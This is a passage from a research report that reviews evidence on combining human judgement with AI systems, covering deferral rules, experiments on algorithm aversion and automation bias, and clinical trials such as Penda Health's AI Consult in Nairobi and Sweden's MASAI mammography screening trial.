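When backed by the full process, CoDoC did slightly better than either the readers or the AI alone, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The preprint's abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the percentages in the table work out to about 20%.

Five companies' systems read the same chest X-rays from Dhaka to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis, so the results can be compared directly. Radiologists working alone picked out 89.4% of people with tuberculosis and cleared 62.4% of those without it.

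| System | Alone: found / cleared | Deferring to a radiologist: found / cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% / 62.5% | 89.3% / 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% / 67.9% | 90.6% / 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

Deferring to radiologists improved the three weakest systems, even though the radiologists were less accurate than any of the five systems. System 5 alone still beat all three combinations on both measures. System 4 with a radiologist cleared slightly more healthy people than system 5 alone but missed more tuberculosis.

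For systems 4 and 5, deferral only exchanged one kind of error for the other. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better rule could have helped by allowing up to ten separate bands and fitting them directly to the test cases, which gives the rule an unfair advantage. Even then, the rule gained almost nothing. The radiologists may still have caught some of these systems' errors, but the scores didn't show which images to send them.

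All the readings came from old records. In a real clinic, radiologists would know that the AI had low confidence on the images they received, and might read them differently. They would also never see the images that the AI misread with high confidence.

The accuracy of a combined system can depend on who reads first. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses of acute respiratory distress syndrome* (2023), accuracy on chest X-rays was 86.9% when the model read first and deferred to a physician if uncertain, but 82.4% when the physician read first and deferred to the model. The model alone scored 84.7%. The model-first gain over that score is small enough to be noise, but the model could handle up to 79% of the cases without a physician. A system for staging liver disease likewise reduced radiologists' readings by 74% to 92%, according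 to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* (2025). For a hospital short of radiologists, the reduced workload may matter more than the extra accuracy.

A rule can also choose which model's advice a person sees. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes a system that switches between two specialist models. One agrees with people where they feel sure, to earn their trust, and the other is accurate where they feel unsure. Each is less accurate overall than a standard model, yet teams advised by the pair were up to 9% more accurate than those advised by the standard model. However, the people's reactions came from a formula that assumes agreement earns trust, and whether real people would respond this way is untested.

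### Four more right answers out of 952

The voting and deferral studies above are all medical. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) applies deferral to 1,586 questions from eight benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini, the small version of OpenAI's GPT-5. More than 420 online workers took part, and three to five of them answered each question. The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence, and the researchers used its most common answer. They set their deferral rules on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952.

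| Benchmark | Questions | People (majority) | GPT-5-mini | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (long articles) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (varied reasoning) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
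| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The gain is four questions in total, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain could well be zero.

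People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would therefore have scored 77.8%. The actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain over the model alone.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but people would have done about as well by copying the model's first choice, since the model alone scored 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

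In another version, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones and sent people the ones it was unsure of. This helped with looking up facts and long articles, but got none of the 17 deception questions right. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model would produce smaller questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive.

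A stronger model would need to beat GPT-5-mini by only half a point to overtake the actual combination, and by 9 points to overtake perfect routing. The gap between gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the radiology cases was 11 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing between the people's answers and the model's could not have produced a score above 31.8%, the sum of their separate scores. The study includes no newer model, and developers' published scores aren't directly comparable because the study used selected questions, such as only the hard part of QuALITY. Still, the frontier systems of December 2026 are so much stronger than GPT-5-mini that they would very probably score above 77.8% on these questions.

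Experts might considerably raise the best performance that the combination can reach. The workers had no special training, and a specialist would presumably correct more of the model's errors on graduate physics or chemistry.

### Why rules capture so little of the possible gain

Part of the 8.9% was probably luck. GPT-5-mini got 31.1% of the questions wrong, and the people's majority answer was right on 29% of those. Random guessing on a question with four options succeeds 25% of the time. Many of the questions had more than four options or no options, so guessing explains only some of the correct answers. But perfect routing counts every lucky guess as correct, and no real rule can distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge.

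A bigger obstacle is that the model is usually right when it and the people disagree, as in the clinical studies where the tool was better than the doctors. Based on the totals, GPT-5-mini was right and the people wrong on 27.9% of the questions, about three times as often as the reverse. Deferring to the people therefore helps only on groups of questions where they are right in most of the disagreements.

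The model's confidence helped to find such questions, but not enough. Among the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence, the model was still right in about 1.2 disagreements for every one in which people were right. Handing all 122 to people would have slightly lowered the score. On the deception benchmarks, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the rule kept the model's answers on Hidden Agenda even though people were slightly more accurate there.

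This does not involve automation bias or algorithm aversion, since people in the basic version never saw the model's answers. Even a team free of both would have had trouble beating GPT-5-mini by much without a better way to tell which answers were right.

The diagnosis study avoids some of the difficulty because a list of five diagnoses can include both partners' answers. Combining all five models put the right diagnosis on the list in 71.8% of cases, compared with 65.0% for Claude alone. But the first choice was right slightly less often (48.2% compared with 48.7%), and someone still has to choose from the list before treating the patient.

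Some signals may be better than confidence for deciding when to ask a person. Xu and colleagues found that people did well on simple searches and at noticing familiar kinds of fraud, while the model was better at multi-step searches and at technical threats. A rule could use the type of question, or measurements of the model's internal activity. It would have to be fitted to cases with known answers, and refitted whenever the model changed.

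## Experiments on rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

A person with the last word can overrule the model on a particular case, which a fixed rule can't do. The person may also reject good advice (algorithm aversion) or accept bad advice (automation bias). Once the person has seen the model's answer, only rejecting good advice can lower the team's score below the model's own. Accepting bad advice misses a chance to make up for other mistakes or to catch up with a stronger system.

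Either error can be the more common one. In the knee MRI study that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, doctors rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. In the colorectal study, doctors lost 5.1% of cases by accepting bad advice and 2.4% by rejecting good advice. Training doctors to trust their tool more might have helped in the first study but would probably have done harm in the second.

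Campagner and colleagues also list algorithm aversion among the biases that make it easier to keep a right answer when the tool is wrong. A general reluctance to follow machines therefore helps people reject bad advice but also makes them reject good advice, while a general willingness makes them accept more of both. To reduce both errors, people have to get better at telling good advice from bad.

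The experiments below compare people with their own model or with other people. None includes a stronger model, so they show why a team falls short of its own model but not whether it could beat a stronger one.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts. In three, participants used application details such as test scores and essay quality to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The researchers built a statistical model for each task from the same kinds of information that participants received.

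Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both, or neither before the paid round. Any forecasts they saw appeared next to the true results. Participants then chose whether the model's or the person's forecasts would determine their pay. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was somebody else.

People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90% to 97% larger on the airline task. The table shows what 1,036 online participants chose in the larger airline study. Its counts come from *Reproducing the original findings*, a teaching page that recalculates them from the original data.

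| Results seen before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's results made people less likely to use it. Across the five studies, the model did better than the human in the practice round for 83% of participants who saw both sets of results. In three of the four studies that could test this, even the participants who had seen the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen its results.

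The average error in this study was 4.3 ranks for the model and 8.3 for people. If people who chose the model could forecast as well as the rest, participants' choices between the model and themselves led to an average error of about 6.0 ranks among those who hadn't seen the model's results and 6.6 among those who had. Always using the model would have reduced both to 4.3. Most of the extra error therefore came from people who would have chosen their own forecasts anyway, and seeing the model's mistakes added about 0.6 ranks.

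Unrealistic expectations of the model probably contributed. Participants who had seen no results expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed only 6. After seeing its results, people lowered their estimate to about 15. They also greatly overestimated themselves, but seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a person's mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one. Participants thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right, so a hope that human judgement would sometimes be perfect doesn't explain their choice.

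Participants in these studies had to use either the model or the person for every paid forecast, while a doctor can follow a model on one patient and overrule it on the next. The studies therefore measure whether people adopt a model, not how well they correct it. The participants also had no relevant expertise and no information that the model lacked, so they had little chance of noticing an unusual fact that made its forecast wrong.

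### Letting people adjust the forecast

In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested letting people adjust a model's forecasts instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. They asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 school students on a maths test, and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people couldn't change the forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. That rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20.

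In a second study, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment made almost no difference:

| Largest permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors overall, but only because more of them used the model. The adjustments themselves seem to have added nothing. In the second round of a third study, people who could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 18.2 for people who used the model unchanged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average error was 20.3 for people who could adjust freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. Participants chose their own method here, so the groups may have differed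 in other ways.

The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, permission to adjust the forecasts raised the share of people who would use another person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who would use an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

Allowing small adjustments to a good model's forecasts seems an easy way for an organisation to get staff to use the model when they would otherwise refuse. It is of little use for beating a stronger model, because the limit prevents large improvements as well as large mistakes. Moving a forecast by at most 2 percentiles can't reduce its error by more than 2. If the average error starts at 17.5, even a perfect adjuster could only reduce it to 15.5, so any system with a smaller error would beat every such team. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may do harm when people know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

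### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Four years after the first of these papers, another research team reported what looks like the opposite result. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, showed them advice, and let them revise. The measure was *weight on advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

$$\text{Weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

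Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, and the advice is 163. If they change their guess to 152, they move 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which means they gave the advice a weight of 45%. Ignoring the advice gives it a weight of 0%, and adopting it fully gives it 100%.

Everyone doing the same task received the same advice, an average of earlier participants' answers. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

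| Task | Weight when labelled as an algorithm's | Weight when labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many of them specialists in decision-making, to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight.

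People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another experiment, participants knew that the algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people and that the human advice came from one of them, chosen at random. A person who wants to be accurate should give about 50% weight to one equally good adviser and practically 100% to an average of 314. Participants gave the person's advice 24%, which was 26 points too low, and the algorithm's 34%, which was 66 points too low.

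Whether giving advice a high weight helps depends on how accurate the advice is. The advice about the photograph was one pound off, so moving towards it nearly always helped, but moving as readily towards badly wrong advice would have hurt. To test whether people can tell good advice from bad, a study has to compare how much weight they give each, and most of these experiments used only good advice.

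### Why the findings differ

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never saw how accurate the algorithm was. In the airline study, people who hadn't seen the model's results also chose it slightly more often than not.

People are also less willing to follow an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. They found that 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. A doctor who disagrees with a model is also choosing between its judgment and their own, so experiments that compare advice from machines with advice from strangers will make doctors look more willing to follow a model than they are.

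Preferences also depend on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies, in which Jackson Lu and others attribute the mixed findings to two perceptions. Roughly, people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't feel that the decision calls for personal treatment. Patients often feel that medical decisions do call for it, but a radiologist reading strangers' scans may care much less.

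Finally, some mistakes put people off more than others. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Across four experiments, such mistakes made people less willing to rely on an algorithm. They had a larger effect than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot, both for a model making numerical estimates and for a language model on a reasoning task. People also avoided another person who made the same blatant mistake. One of the experiments directly replicated an influential earlier study and suggests that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion to algorithms found in that study.

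*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people and finds that consumers respond slightly less favourably to AI on average, by 0.21 standard deviations. The paper argues that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing fast, and often reflects how researchers study it. Consumers' attitudes are also a poor guide to what professionals do with a tool they use every day.

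### Experts and their own judgement

Experts have the most to add to a model but may be the least willing to take its advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 online workers on one estimate and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and were less accurate than the online workers when the advice came from an algorithm.

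The accuracy result is based on only three events. One was whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 cars in 2016, and it delivered 76,230. If a few outcomes had been different, the professionals' caution might have looked wise. The evidence that they discounted advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that doing so made them less accurate.

Radiologists made a similar mistake in their own field. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their judgements more accurate, but the predictions did not on average, because they improved accuracy when the AI system was confident and reduced it when the system was uncertain.

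The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines both sources correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

A hypothetical case shows how these mistakes can add up. Suppose that, starting from even odds, a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% and an AI puts it at 80%. If the AI has already used everything the radiologist saw, and more, the right estimate is 80%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies their odds, 3 to 7 and 4 to 1, and gets 12 to 7, or 63%. If the radiologist also gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, the AI's odds shrink to 2 to 1 and the combined estimate falls to 46%. The radiologist now thinks pneumonia is less likely than not, and rejects good advice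 despite having taken it into account.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. This supports the deferral designs in the previous section. It also means that doctors who see a model's answer can fail to improve on it even when they have useful knowledge of their own, such as the patient's history.

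### Advice that is wrong on purpose

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by planting errors in a model's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor had six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations as well as ordinary resources. For half the doctors, all six recommendations were sound. For the others, three contained deliberate errors.

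Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 7 to 21). All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically, so such training doesn't stop flawed advice from lowering doctors' scores.

Because the trial had no group without AI, the 14-point difference includes two losses. Doctors who see a wrong recommendation lose the help that a right one would have given, and they may also drop a correct idea of their own. Only the second loss is automation bias as this report uses the term.

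The result also doesn't show how much harm a real model would do, because few models now in use would be wrong on half of such cases. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each. If a model were wrong on one case in twenty, the same loss per flawed case would lower the overall score by only 1.4 points, although the patients in those cases would be just as badly off.

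A model's stated confidence may not warn doctors about bad advice. Barone and colleagues describe an evaluation of four families of language models, which tended to report too much confidence. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed worked better than relying on stated confidence in some analyses, but a model can repeat the same error every time. Barone and colleagues also warn that a well-written answer can make a difficult case seem settled when the model is missing information.

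### What changes as models improve

As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could wrongly change. The table shows how many of a model's errors a reviewer would have to fix to match the model's own score, assuming the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the right answers from any model.

| Model's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Share of errors to fix to break even |
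|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 90% | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | impossible |

When the model is 99% accurate, the reviewer spoils more correct answers than the model gets wrong, so even fixing every error wouldn't make up for the loss. A rate of bad overrides that hardly matters with a weak model can therefore make review lower the accuracy of a strong one.

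The clinical data agree that overruling a better tool costs more. In the colorectal study, where the tool was less accurate than the doctors, every 100 overrides produced a net gain of 58 right answers. In the knee MRI study, where the tool was more accurate, every 100 overrides lost 8. (Both figures leave out cases where the doctor's first judgement agreed with the tool.)

It is less clear that people accept more bad advice from better models, and the seven clinical studies show no sign of it. When the tool was wrong, doctors abandoned between 9% and 22% of their correct initial judgements with the four tools that were right at least 80% of the time, and between 10% and 36% with the three less accurate tools.

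That comparison can't settle the matter because the tasks and doctors differed. All four of the better tools were also simulated, while two of the three others were real, and doctors may be more sceptical of a simulated tool. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study, where the researcher varied the quality of the advice at random, showed the opposite pattern and became careless with a better AI.

People do badly on the questions that models get wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues in the previous section, people's majority answer was right on 29% of the questions that GPT-5-mini missed and on about 60% of those it got right. When the panels in Shi and colleagues' study worked without help, the figures were 37% for the questions Sonnet missed and 76% for those it got right. People and models evidently find many of the same questions hard. As models improve, they presumably solve the easier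 of these questions first, leaving people with the harder ones. A stronger model's remaining errors may therefore be harder to catch, but neither comparison shows this, because each uses only one model.

If blatant mistakes cause much of the aversion, people should reject good advice less often when it comes from models that seldom make such mistakes. The 2% in the table would then shrink as models got better. This would help people with frontier systems more than people with weaker models, who would still see mistakes that made them distrust the advice.

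### A weaker model with familiar faults

A person working with a weaker model can therefore correct its visible mistakes easily, but those mistakes may also make the person doubt the model when it is right. In the first of Müller-Trede and colleagues' experiments, increasing people's expertise reduced this doubt. A doctor who understands why a model failed on one case probably has less reason to distrust it on the others.

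Knowing where a model makes mistakes is much more useful than knowing only that it makes them. The airline participants saw a handful of errors with no obvious pattern, so they learned only that the model could be wrong. Many concluded that they should stop using it altogether.

Suppose instead that a hospital has used the same model for two years and has learned that the model reads children's scans poorly. Out of 1,000 scans, the model reads 750 adult scans with 90% accuracy and 250 children's scans with 50% accuracy, so it gets 800 right. If a radiologist who is right 85% of the time reads all the children's scans, and the hospital accepts the model's answers on the adult scans, the total rises to about 888. The radiologist doesn't have to spot individual errors and can't overturn any of the model's correct answers on the adult scans.

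This is a large gain, but it might not be enough to beat the frontier system. With an 11-point gap between the models, like the one on the radiology cases in the first section, the frontier system would get about 910 right, and the radiologist would have to read nearly 95% of the children's scans correctly to beat it. Knowing a model's faults helps most when they are concentrated in a kind of case that people handle very well.

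The hospital would also need to find the weak spot from recorded outcomes, because impressions can mislead. In the studies of business students, participants rated people above the model at noticing exceptions and finding underrated candidates. Yet Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's forecasts correlated only 0.16 with the students' actual performance, compared with 0.53 for the model's. If the hospital used such beliefs to list a model's faults, it would send people many cases that the model handles better.

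## Clinical tools in everyday use

Trials on written cases measure doctors' answers, but a better answer helps a patient only if the clinician acts on it and the patient would otherwise have done worse. The closest field test of a modest language model under human judgement took place at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a year's internship and may see five or six patients an hour.

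### Checking notes in Nairobi

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinician fills in a field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on to the next.
2. The software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, together with a summary of local guidelines and some worked examples.
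3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician makes every decision. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it is awkward to act on advice that arrives after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient. By the time Penda's patient-outcomes trial ran, from April to July 2025, OpenAI had released o3, which Korom and colleagues call the company's most capable model in health, so GPT-4o was a weaker model in this report's sense.

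Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case that shows how a clinician and an AI tool can complement each other. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the prompt, but the tool couldn't have listened to his chest.

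Korom and colleagues studied the tool's effect on errors across 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Outside physicians graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Judging from the other figures in the paper, about 29% of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

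The graders still found a treatment error in roughly half the visits where the clinician had the tool. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since two physicians grading the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

The benefit depended heavily on how Penda managed the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance, and clinicians left many red warnings unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and told each clinician how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group, where the model ran but clinicians did not see its warnings. After these changes, the same model was associated with a reduction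 in treatment errors three times as large as in the first month. However, ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also rewards them for agreeing with the model when it is wrong.

### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcomes trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Again, a random half of the officers used the tool. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

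Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it.

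The adjusted estimate is equivalent to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate but not an effect this small. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that detecting such an effect would take a trial of about 139,000 people. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, his co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Better decisions may therefore make little measurable difference.

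The clinicians' notes did improve. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or at diagnosing high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Those comparisons covered fewer patients, so they could have missed a modest gain. The tool prompts clinicians to write more and lets them copy its suggestions, so their notes may have improved more than their care.

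### Good warnings ignored and bad advice kept

The same family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases.

As in the knee MRI study, the main problem was therefore that clinicians rejected sound advice. They fully followed at most about a fifth of the sound warnings. Some of their partial responses were presumably sensible compromises, but the reviewers evidently didn't think most of them were.

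Clinicians also let bad advice through. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had an earlier version that they had to open themselves. The model made a harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes, although some clinicians may have had the same bad idea before they asked. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely gone by the final version.

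Penda's staff had audited 100 uses of the earlier version and found no harmful advice. At the rate the outside physicians found, about eight of those uses would have included harmful advice, so the two groups very probably applied different standards. An organisation that checks its own tool may conclude that its staff have little to correct.

The Penda studies compared clinicians with and without the tool. No arm tested GPT-4o alone, a stronger model alone, or clinicians with a stronger model. GPT-4o also commented on clinicians' plans instead of writing its own, so there is no model score to subtract from the team's, and net correction can't be calculated. Only about 2% of treatments failed in either group, so even a perfect system could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial of this size might well have missed the difference even if a system acting on its own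 advice would have done better, as the reviewers' verdict on the red warnings might suggest.

### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Clinicians ignored computer warnings long before language models. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in prescribing software.

Frequent false alarms are one reason. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. In pairs of patients where only one developed sepsis, the model gave that patient the higher risk score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

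Even a much better tool can produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a tool flags 16 of them along with 10% of the others. Of its 114 alerts, 98 are false. If a proper check takes three minutes, a nurse would need nearly six hours to find the 16 patients. A nurse who dismisses every alert without looking will be right 86% of the time, and the hospital will still record that a person reviewed each one, although the outcome of this nominal review no longer depends on the patient.

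Penda tried to avoid this by adjusting when the tool raised red warnings. An early version asked for more detailed patient histories than clinicians there normally took. Because of a programming fault, acknowledging one red warning could also trigger another. Penda fixed both problems, but clinicians still left many valid warnings unresolved until managers began tracking them. Accurate alerts aren't enough if people lack the time or motivation to act on them.

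Rare errors can make review nominal too, as Dell'Acqua's careless recruiters suggest, except that reviewers then learn to accept everything instead of dismissing it.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Software can also determine which cases get more of a clinician's limited attention. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this with mammograms from about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

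The trial's latest report is *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). It covers *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The table combines its results with the trial's earlier detection figures, as Sánchez reports them.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
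|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If every woman in the standard group had exactly two readings, then only about one in nine women in the AI group had a second reader.

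AusDoc's headline overstates the result for interval cancers. The 12% reduction amounts to roughly 82 cancers instead of 93, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next round. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

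MASAI is strong evidence that an imperfect AI system can help radiologists find more cancers with much less work. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara 1.7.0. It was probably well behind the best available by the time the results came out, since the screening took place in 2021 and 2022. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, and unlike in CoDoC, the AI system only affected how many radiologists read each one. The trial therefore can't show whether this system, or a better one, would have found as many cancers by itself.

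### Faster but no more accurate

Software can also save doctors time without improving their diagnoses. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (September 2026) covered the ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues had reported in a preprint in August. The trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, with 82 physicians from seven hospitals. The physicians diagnosed rheumatology cases first without help and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual search tools.

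| | Prof. Valmed | Usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis right, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The trial compared doctors who had Prof. Valmed with doctors who didn't. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the doctors with the software took less than half as long. RheumNow reports that the software outperformed human physicians for speed, although doctors were using it.

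Yesil Science considers the result dangerous, arguing that faster work just means making confident mistakes faster. That seems too harsh, because the error rate per case was about the same and a doctor could spend the two minutes saved on something else. According to Yesil Science, the researchers also saw signs of overconfidence and over-reliance on the software, which is more worrying.

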